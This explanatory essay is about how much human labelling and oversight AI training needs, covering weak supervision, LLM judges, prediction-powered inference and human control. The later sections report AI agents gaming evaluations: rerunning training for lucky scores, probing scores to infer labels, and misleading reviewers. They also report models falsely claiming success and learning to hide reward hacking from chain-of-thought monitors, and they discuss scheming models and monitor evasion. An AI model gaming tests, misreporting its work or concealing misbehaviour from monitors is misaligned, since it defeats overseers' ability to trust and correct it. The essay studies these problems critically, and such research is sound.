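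Some training methods depend on this regularity. In contrastive learning, a common kind of self-supervised learning, a program makes two altered versions of each picture, for example by cropping or flipping it. The network learns to represent the two versions similarly and different pictures differently. This works if each picture has one main object that remains recognizable after the alterations. But if the picture is a head scan with a small bleed on one side, one crop may contain the bleed and the other may not. Training then pushes the network to treat the two crops alike, and so to ignore the bleed. Somebody therefore has to know which alterations are harmless. Flipping, in Lao's example, is fine for most objects but can change the meaning of a road sign.

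DINO is a family of vision models trained without labels. Researchers often test such models by training a simple classifier on their internal representations to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large collection organised by object. Lao reports that training DINO models on more pictures improved their results on this test when the pictures centred on objects, but worsened them when the pictures were generic. ImageNet photographs also mostly centre on objects, so part of the drop may come from a mismatch between the generic pictures and the test. A test on street scenes might have favoured the generic pictures.

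Many methods inherit these choices from someone else's model. Lao's team read all 287 papers from 2020 to 2025 with "unsupervised" in the title at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The share that relied on an outside pretrained model rose steadily, and much of that reliance was on a few model families, including DINO and CLIP. CLIP learned from pictures paired with text from the web, so a method built on it can count as unsupervised even though it depends on captions that people wrote. The word "unsupervised" appeared in nearly 4% of CVPR titles in 2021 and about 1% in 2025. Lao suggests that pretraining is now so standard that researchers no longer advertise it, but the counts can't establish the reason.

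Some of the structure in unlabelled data doesn't come from people. When a camera moves, nearby things shift across the image more than distant ones, so a network can learn to estimate depth by checking whether its estimates fit several views of a scene. Things that move independently of their surroundings are usually separate objects. Lao accepts that geometry and motion are sources of knowledge, and notes that what a network learns from depth can help it recognise what is in a scene. Learning from geometry and motion is probably as close as computer vision gets to learning without human supervision, though people still choose what to film.

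Lao thinks researchers should list the human choices behind a learning system, and proposes a short checklist covering pretrained models, the source and filtering of the data, and the alterations that a network learned to ignore. Lao agrees that every learning system involves such choices, and one could object that this makes the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning mostly a matter of words. Even so, a hospital buying software to read scans would learn more from the checklist than from being told that the software is "unsupervised".

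### Trusted labels used for tuning

Every training method has settings, such as how fast to learn and when to stop. Researchers usually choose them by measuring accuracy on a validation set, which is data kept out of training. In weak supervision research, these sets often had trusted labels. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked whether training directly on those labels would be better.

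One study compared five weakly supervised methods on eight English datasets. The weak labels came mostly from simple rules such as keyword searches, and the validation sets had about 200 to 12,000 trusted examples. Fine-tuning the same language model on these trusted examples alone beat all five methods in almost every case.

The methods also failed without the trusted labels, although they had seemed to need only weak ones. When researchers used trusted labels to choose the settings, every method produced a model more accurate than the weak labels it had learned from. When they used weak labels instead, the models were barely more accurate than the weak labels and no better than models with random settings.

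A small number of trusted labels was enough for tuning, and the benefit mostly levelled off at about 30 examples per class. But training directly on even fewer trusted examples often made the weak labels unnecessary. One of the best weakly supervised methods still beat direct training when there were fewer than five trusted examples per class, but direct training usually matched or beat it with 10 to 20. For finding names in text, direct training needed 50 trusted sentences to do this on one dataset and 400 on another, which was 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled sentences.

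A project with both kinds of label can train on the weak ones first and then on the trusted ones. Plain fine-tuning done this way did as well as the more elaborate methods. However, once a project had 50 trusted examples per class, or 500 trusted sentences for finding names, training on weak labels first improved results by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

The choice of trusted examples also mattered. Results were best when about half of them contradicted the weak labels, and got much worse when more than 70% agreed. A scan that both the rules and the radiologist label "no haemorrhage" does little to correct a model that misses small bleeds. An expert with limited time should therefore look for cases where the rules are probably wrong.

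A later paper by Zhang and colleagues, *Stronger Than You Think*, supports some of these conclusions. On the older datasets, training directly on fewer than 200 trusted labels matched weak supervision on four of six tasks. Some harder tasks needed more than 1,000. In a test on unfair terms in online contracts, direct training was still about 5% behind after using all 200 trusted labels available. A law student had written the rules for that task after seeing 24 labelled examples. Good rules can therefore be worth more than they appeared to be on Zhu and colleagues' datasets. But Zhang and colleagues also used trusted labels to decide when to stop training, so their experiments don't show that weak supervision can do without them.

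Trusted labels also keep their advantage when language models do the labelling. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) compared human labels with those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. With equal numbers of training examples, every model performed better on average when trained on human labels. The gap narrowed when the researchers used all the machine-labelled tweets, but combining human and machine labels rarely beat using human labels alone.

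### Uneven tuning and older methods

Trusted validation labels can also distort comparisons between methods. Partial-label learning, by its usual definition, has only candidate labels and no trusted ones. Most researchers tuned their methods on trusted labels anyway, which was unfair to those who didn't. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*, also found two papers that ranked the same methods very differently despite using the same implementations, networks and datasets. They suspect that small differences in settings and data preparation caused the disagreement.

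The PLENCH benchmark compares 27 methods on 11 datasets under common rules. For two of the datasets, ten people looked at each of 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and could choose several possible classes. The first dataset keeps every class that anyone chose for a picture as a candidate. The second keeps only the longest list that any one person gave, which often leaves out the correct class. The table shows accuracy with one kind of network.

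| Method | Year | All candidates | Longest list |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRODEN | 2020 | 86.0% | 75.0% |
| CAVL | 2022 | 68.1% | 63.6% |
| PiCO | 2022 | 79.2% | 74.1% |
| ABLE | 2022 | 85.9% | 75.5% |
| DIRK | 2024 | 85.9% | 80.3% |

PRODEN, which weights each candidate label by the network's current probabilities, matched or beat most of its more complicated successors on the first dataset. On the second, most newer methods still did worse than PRODEN, but a few did better, with DIRK more than five points ahead. The benchmark shows that uneven tuning had exaggerated the progress since PRODEN, but it doesn't show that the later work was useless, because no method won everywhere.

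PLENCH also offers a way to tune without trusted labels, using the covering rate, which is the share of validation examples for which the model's answer is among the candidates. This rate overstates accuracy because a wrong answer may also be among the candidates. If the model is right at least 80% of the time, and no wrong class has more than a 30% chance of being a candidate, the overstatement is at most $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$, or six percentage points. On the first dataset, tuning PRODEN by covering rate gave 85.95% accuracy, compared with 86.03% from using trusted labels to choose both the settings and the stopping point.

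This works if the wrong candidates vary at random. If two ministers always appear together in the captions, the covering rate is the same whichever of their names the model gives to a face. The covering rate can help choose a model, but PLENCH still measured every model's final accuracy on trusted labels.

### Thirty thousand cases without a failure

The number of trusted labels that a test needs depends on how rare the failures have to be. If a model fails on a share $p$ of cases, independently of one another, the probability that $n$ cases contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

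$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A radiologist who checks 300 of a model's reports and finds no failures can conclude that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 reports with no failures, and considerably more if even one failure turns up.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
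|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The calculation assumes the test cases are a random sample of the cases the model will be used on. Average performance is also a poor guide to performance on rare kinds of case. In the earlier set of head scans, 2.5% showed small bleeds. Showing that a model misses fewer than 1% of small bleeds takes 300 of them, and a random sample would need about 12,000 scans to contain that many.

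The checker must also recognise every failure. If a checker notices only half of them, the number of cases needed doubles to 60,000, and if a checker notices one in ten, as the annotators did with small bleeds, it rises to 300,000. No number of cases is enough to find failures that nobody can recognise.

Even trusted labels are sometimes wrong, and their errors matter more as models improve. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures that models often get wrong. In the half that came from ImageNet, 32.4% of the labels were wrong, and correcting them raised the best model's measured accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of the five best models' apparent errors were on pictures with wrong or doubtful labels. The ranking of models hardly changed, so the faulty labels were still good enough for comparing models, but not for measuring how accurate they were. If even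 one label in 1,000 were wrong, a test of 30,000 cases would produce about 30 apparent failures. People would have to recheck all of them to show that a model's failure rate was below 1 in 10,000.

### A few human labels and many model labels

A language model can check far more cases than a radiologist can, but its verdicts may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. The model judges a large sample, a person judges a small one, and the small sample shows how far off the model is on average. The estimate is

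$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i)}_{\text{model's average, large sample}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(x_j) - y_j\big)}_{\text{model's average error, small sample}}$$

where $f$ is the model's verdict and $y_j$ is the trusted label.

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of its AI-written reports contain an error. A judge model reads 100,000 reports and flags 12% of them. A radiologist reads another 500, chosen at random, and finds errors in 50. The judge flags 65 of the same 500, including 45 of the 50 with errors. On this sample, the judge's rate is 13% and the radiologist's is 10%, so the judge overstates the error rate by three percentage points. Subtracting that from 12% gives a corrected estimate of 9%.

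The margin of error is smaller than it would be with the radiologist's verdicts alone because the judge is usually right. The radiologist's verdicts have a variance of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ across reports, but the difference between the judge's verdict and the radiologist's has a variance of only 0.049. The average of 500 such differences is therefore more precise than the average of 500 of the radiologist's verdicts.

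*PPI++* (2023) improves the method by taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the radiologist's own. The weight $\lambda$ on the corrected estimate depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the radiologist's, and here it is 0.68.

| Method | Estimated error rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12.0% | ±0.2, plus an unknown bias |
| Radiologist alone | 10.0% | ±2.6 |
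| Prediction-powered inference | 9.0% | ±2.0 |
| Weighted version | 9.3% | ±1.7 |

The judge alone has by far the smallest margin of error, but its result is the least trustworthy because reading more reports doesn't reduce its bias. With the weighted version, the radiologist's 500 checks are as informative as about 1,200 ordinary ones. A useless judge would get a weight near zero, so the weighted version is essentially never worse than human labels alone.

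*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the estimate. A judge trained on those 500 reports would look more accurate on them than it is on the rest, and the correction would be too small. The 500 must also be a random sample. The method corrects for the judge's differences from the radiologist, so if both miss small bleeds, the estimate will leave them out too.

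*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) compares several imperfect sources of labels instead of using trusted ones, much as label models do to estimate the accuracy of written rules. The method assumes that the sources' errors are independent after accounting for observed features, such as how hard a text is to label. In simulations based on real data, it had little bias, whereas uncorrected labels gave misleading results even when they were fairly accurate. But nobody can check the assumption without trusted labels, and language models often share misconceptions, so their errors may not be independent. Many projects do less to correct for errors. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most systems with model judges either treat the verdicts as correct or use rules of thumb, such as asking the question in several ways.

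### Judging a better model

A model judge helps least when a new model has just come out and experts haven't yet tested it, which is also when using one is most tempting. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) shows that an uncorrected judge can even rank better models in reverse order.

Suppose a judge answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and several newer models get all of those questions right and at least some of the others. The judge marks any answer that differs from its own as wrong, so its scores fall as the models improve. A model with 85% accuracy disagrees with the judge on 5% of the questions and scores 95%. A model with 95% accuracy scores 85%, and a perfect model scores 80%.

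High agreement with experts isn't enough to prevent this. If a judge is right on 95% of cases for every model, it could still overstate or understate a model's score by up to five points. In the worst case, it can reliably rank only models whose true scores differ by more than ten points, and leading models' scores are often much closer than that.

Prediction-powered inference removes the bias, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many trusted labels it can save. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, each trusted label is worth at most

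$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

ordinary ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. They then show that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right. A judge no better than the tested model can therefore at most halve the number of trusted labels needed.

The theorem covers any method that gives an unbiased estimate from right-or-wrong scores on a random sample, without modelling how scores depend on the particular question. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference. If the judge makes a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the tested model's number of mistakes, the limit rises to $2/\varepsilon$, so a judge with half as many mistakes could in principle save three-quarters of the labels.

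In the hospital example, the judge agreed with the radiologist on 95% of the reports, and the reports were right 90% of the time. That was enough for it to save more than half the labels. Suppose the hospital installs a better model whose reports are right 97% of the time. If the judge still catches 90% of errors and flags correct reports as often as before, its agreement with the radiologist stays at about 95%. But each of the radiologist's checks is now worth about 1.5 ordinary ones, down from 2.4, because errors are so rare that most of the judge's flags are false alarms.

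The savings in the experiments were mostly smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, a right-or-wrong verdict more than doubled the value of trusted labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, GPT-4's verdicts never doubled it. Those judges are old, but the theorem compares the judge with the tested model, so it still applies when a new judge evaluates an even newer model.

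The limit can sometimes be avoided. Checking a proof can be much easier than finding it, and a specialised judge with plenty of training data may be better at judging than the tested model is at the task. More careful sampling can also help, though it rarely saved more than half the labels when the tested model was about as good as the judge. Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit applies to crowd workers too. If the workers' majority vote is less accurate than the model, collecting more votes is a poor substitute for asking an expert.

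When failures are very rare, people can find some with little work by checking everything the judge flags, but the dangerous failures are the ones it misses. To show directly that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the unflagged cases are failures, people would again have to check about 30,000 of them. They could instead measure how often the judge misses failures by testing it on known ones. If it catches 30 out of 30, it probably misses fewer than 10% of failures like those, but the real failures may be of a kind that nobody thought to include in the test.

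### What companies still pay people for

The market for human training data has moved towards work that models can't yet do. In 2022, OpenAI's contractors wrote and ranked answers to ordinary requests. By 2026, companies were advertising for lawyers, physicists and software engineers. Companies have less reason to pay people for answers that a stronger model could write, but they still buy comparisons between answers. They also need specialists to supply hard problems with known solutions, rubrics for scoring open-ended work, and trusted test labels.

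A label describes one output, but a rubric, such as a doctor's checklist for the question about a feverish child, can score every answer a model gives to that question. If training samples 16 answers each time the question comes up, as DeepSeek's did, the checklist provides 16 scores. This makes an hour of an expert's expensive time easier to justify, even if the rubric takes much longer to write than a label.

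Testing costs are harder to cut. If each check takes five minutes, 30,000 checks take 2,500 hours. That would cost $425,000 at the $170 an hour advertised for physicists, or $1 million at the top rate of $400 for lawyers. The hospital could reuse an answer key for a new model, as long as the test cases hadn't leaked into the training data. But if the outputs are written reports, the radiologist has to read the new model's reports too. Even with a judge to help, the old corrections for its bias may no longer hold, because that bias can differ greatly from one model to the next.

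## How far can supervision be reduced before oversight is lost?

People can stop labelling training data, and even let AI systems design the training, without losing oversight of a model, as long as they can test the result. This stops working for tasks that people judge badly, because they can't trust the tests either. Researchers disagree about how much of AI safety work consists of such tasks. Some governments want people to keep control regardless of the answer.

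### What oversight needs

To oversee a trained system, people need to agree on its aim, have some tests they trust, be able to see its failures, and have the power to correct them. Removing labels from training affects each of these requirements differently.

The hospital can still set the system's aim if someone else decides the borderline cases that labellers used to decide. It can also still test the system if it keeps paying for trusted test labels, which can cost more than the training labels did.

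The power to correct an AI system depends little on how its training data was labelled. A hospital can switch off its scan-reading software no matter who labelled the training scans, unless it has since let its radiologists go and can't manage without the software. Governments often lack this power over AI companies for legal reasons. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists a power to stop, statutory access to models and mandatory incident reporting among the things missing from UK regulation.

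The most fragile condition is that failures remain visible. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. All three need evidence that a person or a program can read. People who stop labelling lose some of their sense of where a model goes wrong, but adding supervision in the wrong place can also destroy the evidence.

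### Letting AI do the supervising

Wen and colleagues, including Jan Leike of Anthropic, want AI to do most of the supervising while people design the tests. They base this view on their agents' high scores in weak-to-strong training. They argue that research problems with measurable results are already practical to automate, and that the bottleneck becomes finding measures on which agents can improve without overfitting.

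In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults of language models, including deception, flattery, made-up claims and leaks of private information. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. Each score was the method's improvement over the untrained model, as a share of the improvement needed for a perfect result.

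The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't neglect one benchmark and make up for it on the others.

The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and about three-quarters of their methods used text the small model had written itself. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the researchers trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize, which supports the idea that human effort matters in choosing the tests.

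For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of the difference is luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents have a clearer advantage in cost, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

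In another test, closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% in an automated audit of all ten faults. The data that produced it contained only about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and other Claude models carried out and judged the audit.

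Much depends on the design of the tests, and these had a weakness. A rule disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but the samples were so small that a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could go undetected. All ten winning methods passed even though each lowered the model's scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say the rule excludes a collapse but not a decline.

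Agents also cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had rerun the same training to get a lucky score. Ten copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight, agents tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of these became a winning method.

Agents cheated more inventively in Wen and colleagues' earlier experiment. Some used their unlimited scoring requests to work out correct labels by changing a single test answer and checking whether the score went up. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers had not predicted any of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix, so even a person who designs a good test may not foresee how a capable agent will get around it.

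### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute object that benchmarks leave the hardest question to someone's judgment, namely whether the results mean that the next model is safe. In the plan they examine, people and AI agents together estimate the probability that the next model is scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, that model joins the research on its successor. An estimate that is too low could therefore let a scheming model help develop the next one.

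Small risks add up in such a chain. If each estimate had an independent 5% chance of being badly wrong without anyone noticing, a chain of ten would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one such error.

Besides the effects of training on reviewers' approval, Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI-written research may be harder for people to check than human research. Its mistakes may be unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. There will also be much more research to read, and people may be unable to understand some of the arguments.

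Correct results can still add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies each test a model for scheming. An honest model always passes, and a scheming one passes a third of the time. If the model was equally likely to be honest or scheming beforehand and the studies are independent, ten passes reduce the probability that it is scheming to about 1 in 59,000.

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong, in which case every model passes every test. Then

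$$P(\text{scheming} \mid \text{ten passes}) = \frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 3^{-10}}{1 + 0.1 + 0.9 \times 3^{-10}} \approx \frac{1}{11}$$

The conclusion can be off by a factor of more than 5,000 even if no individual study contains a mistake. Another hundred studies based on the same theory would leave the probability at 1 in 11. The researcher who assembles the evidence has to notice the shared assumption and estimate how likely it is to be wrong, and no benchmark measures that skill.

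Human scientists have made collective mistakes like this too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Repeated testing corrects such errors in most fields. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this, because researchers may discover that an assessment was overconfident only after a dangerous model has been released.

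This argument is about what could happen, and the evidence for it so far is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. But the developers caught that behaviour, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Nobody has yet measured how many serious errors survive human review in a large body of AI-written research. Bowkis and colleagues propose ways to do so, such as having one team hide errors in a set of papers while another looks for them with AI assistance.

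### Helping the judge

Scalable oversight methods help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. The simplest is critique, in which a model points out possible flaws in an output and a person decides whether they are real. A person who would have missed a bug in a long program may recognise it once the model points to the line.

In debate, two models argue for different answers, and a judge picks the winner. Suppose a safety report has ten chapters, each resting on ten claims, and each claim rests on ten facts. Checking the whole report would mean checking 1,000 facts. In a debate, the model arguing against the report has to name the faulty chapter, then the faulty claim within it, then the faulty fact, and the judge checks only that fact. Training rewards the models for winning, in the hope that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one.

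Other methods split the task. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a question into parts, gives each part to a copy of a model, and combines the answers. A new model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the process repeats with harder questions. In recursive reward modelling, people use models trained on easier tasks to help evaluate outputs on a harder task, then train a reward model on those evaluations.

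Debate worked well in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024). Two models that had read a long story argued for different answers to a question about it, and the judges could see only the arguments and verified quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. In the study where readers approved more wrong answers after training, only one model argued, so an opponent seems to help a good deal. But every question here could be settled from the story, and a program could verify the quotations, neither of which is true of a dispute about what an experiment implies for a future model.

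The gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen also matters. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) had models of different strengths play games against one another, with one side as the overseer. They estimated that when the overseen model is 400 Elo points stronger, oversight succeeds about 52% of the time in debate and 10% of the time in finding a backdoor hidden in code. In chess, a player with that advantage would be expected to score about 91%. The exact numbers may not apply outside these games, but success differed so much between tasks that general claims such as "debate works" or "oversight fails" seem premature.

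Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles to using these methods for safety assessments. Some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgements, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. The methods also assume that somebody can easily recombine the answers. In the example of ten studies with a shared theory, debating each study separately would reveal nothing wrong. A good critic could attack the shared theory, but two copies of the same model may both accept it. Splitting a task helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and it is still an open question whether they are for this kind of research.

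### When training hides the evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and overseers can read it. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI study from 2025, used one model to read another's reasoning and look for reward hacking in programming tasks. This caught far more reward hacking than looking at actions and outputs alone. GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, so a weaker overseer can be effective when the evidence is in plain language.

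If a monitor penalises a model during training whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model can learn to cheat without mentioning it. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard task. Four fail honestly, two cheat and mention it in the reasoning, and two cheat without mentioning it. If the monitor reduces the reward for openly cheating to zero, only the silent cheats earn a reward of 1. Under the update rule from DeepSeek's training, each silent cheat gets an advantage of 1.73, and every other attempt gets −0.58. Training then makes silent cheating more likely and treats admitted cheating no differently from an honest failure.

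The OpenAI researchers found that light use of this training produced more capable and better-behaved agents. But with enough pressure, models learned to hide their intentions, as the blogger thezvi explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. His rule is to train only on the final output and never on the evidence used to detect misbehaviour.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally also applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's full safety report. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

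If the number of hacks grew in line with those signs, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, and the silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone monitoring the training by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking fast. The run was small and was not part of any production model. But in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the rate at which the model mentioned hacking stayed about the same, so the penalty is the likely cause.

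The same thing can happen without a penalty on the content of the reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model, similar to the one DeepSeek uses. The models still learned to hack, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem, perhaps because honest-sounding reasoning is closer to what the original model would have written.

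*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports, based on the AI Security Institute's tests, that many of the properties that let overseers catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected.

These results matter for the plan to let AI do the supervising, because the monitor that flagged 39 methods in Chen and colleagues' experiment could read the agents' reasoning. One agent had described rerunning its training as "just a lottery". An agent that cheated without writing about it would have been harder to catch. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate of cheating is weak evidence of how an agent that does try would behave.

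Readable reasoning was never complete evidence. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call it imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it. This is easy when it means leaving out a training penalty, but harder when it means giving up the better performance of a less readable model.

### Human control as a principle

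Another position is that people must keep control of AI whether or not machines could supervise one another well. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to adopt this as a core principle. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wants an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would require that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers would have to disclose risks and report incidents, and independent experts would check their work. Countries would also commit to using AI for good.

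Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. However, the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

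Neither the principle nor Article 14 requires human labels in training. A hospital could use a scan-reading model trained on labels it generated itself and still meet a demand for human control, provided that a radiologist could recognise the model's mistakes and overrule it.

The best argument for the principle is about who gets to decide. If a company releases a system nobody can control, the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk. Burnham says elected governments should shape the technology's future. The company can't answer this argument by citing a low estimate of the risk, because it made the estimate and chose what counts as low.

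But a right to intervene is useful only to someone who knows when to use it. A law that makes a company install a stop button and train someone to press it can't make hidden failures visible. In a letter to Burnham, the AI Security Institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

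### Checks in name only

Human checks can also fail when the evidence is visible. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence or one's own judgement contradicts it. Article 14 names this bias and requires that overseers be aware of it.

Automation bias can be strong even among specialists who are doing familiar work and can see the evidence for themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort breast scans into standard risk categories, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

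Experience helped, but less supervision in training could make experienced overseers scarcer. A radiologist who mostly approves AI reports gets less practice at reading scans alone. A reviewer with many reports to check may also have to hurry, and Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to grow as agents produce more research. *Checking, checking* (Sandle, 2026), which discusses a business survey, makes the general point that organisations shouldn't treat human oversight as a guaranteed safeguard.

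A useless check is hard to spot when most of the work being checked is correct. If 20 of every 1,000 AI-written reports contain an error, a radiologist who approves all of them without reading will be right 98% of the time. The hospital can detect this by slipping in reports with known errors and counting how many the radiologist catches. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. The test shows whether the radiologist is catching errors, but only the kinds of errors that the hospital knows how to produce.

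The experiment is evidence that showing people a machine's answer first is a poor way to use their judgement. It doesn't show that human checks should be dropped, as some people who think the checks are mostly nominal conclude. If a radiologist reads a random sample of scans before seeing the AI's reports, the reports can't sway those readings, which also provide the trusted labels needed for a test.

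### Facts and acceptable risks

Chen and colleagues and Bowkis and colleagues disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to faults that a benchmark or an automated audit can measure, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on why harder tasks may be different. Part of the remaining dispute is the factual question of whether success on measurable faults carries over to faults nobody has learned to measure. The methods did generalize to unseen benchmarks, but those tested the same ten faults. A better test would give agents and non-experts a research problem whose answer only specialists know, or one that researchers solved after the agents' training data ended, both of which Bowkis and colleagues suggest.

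A company that relies on human approval could, with little effort, test its reviewers by planting mistakes, measuring how often they notice them, and publishing the result. Until it does, there is no good reason to assume that having a person in the process makes it safe.

Even if both sides agreed on how likely a serious fault was, they would still have to decide how much risk to accept. A bad method in Chen and colleagues' main experiment wasted half an hour on one computer chip, so it made sense to let agents try hundreds. For a widely used model with access to people's money and email, a 1% chance of a serious hidden fault might be far too high. Burnham doesn't treat the loss of human control as something to weigh against benefits at all.

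The dispute over readable reasoning involves both kinds of question. In September 2026, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus objected in his post *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) to a reported OpenAI technique that would reveal less of a model's thinking. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues on grounds of accountability that AI must not be made more capable in ways that make it harder for people to scrutinise. Experiments can measure how many failures a monitor would miss if the reasoning became unreadable, and how much more useful the model would be, but how many missed failures to accept for that usefulness is a value judgement, which the company selling the model currently makes.
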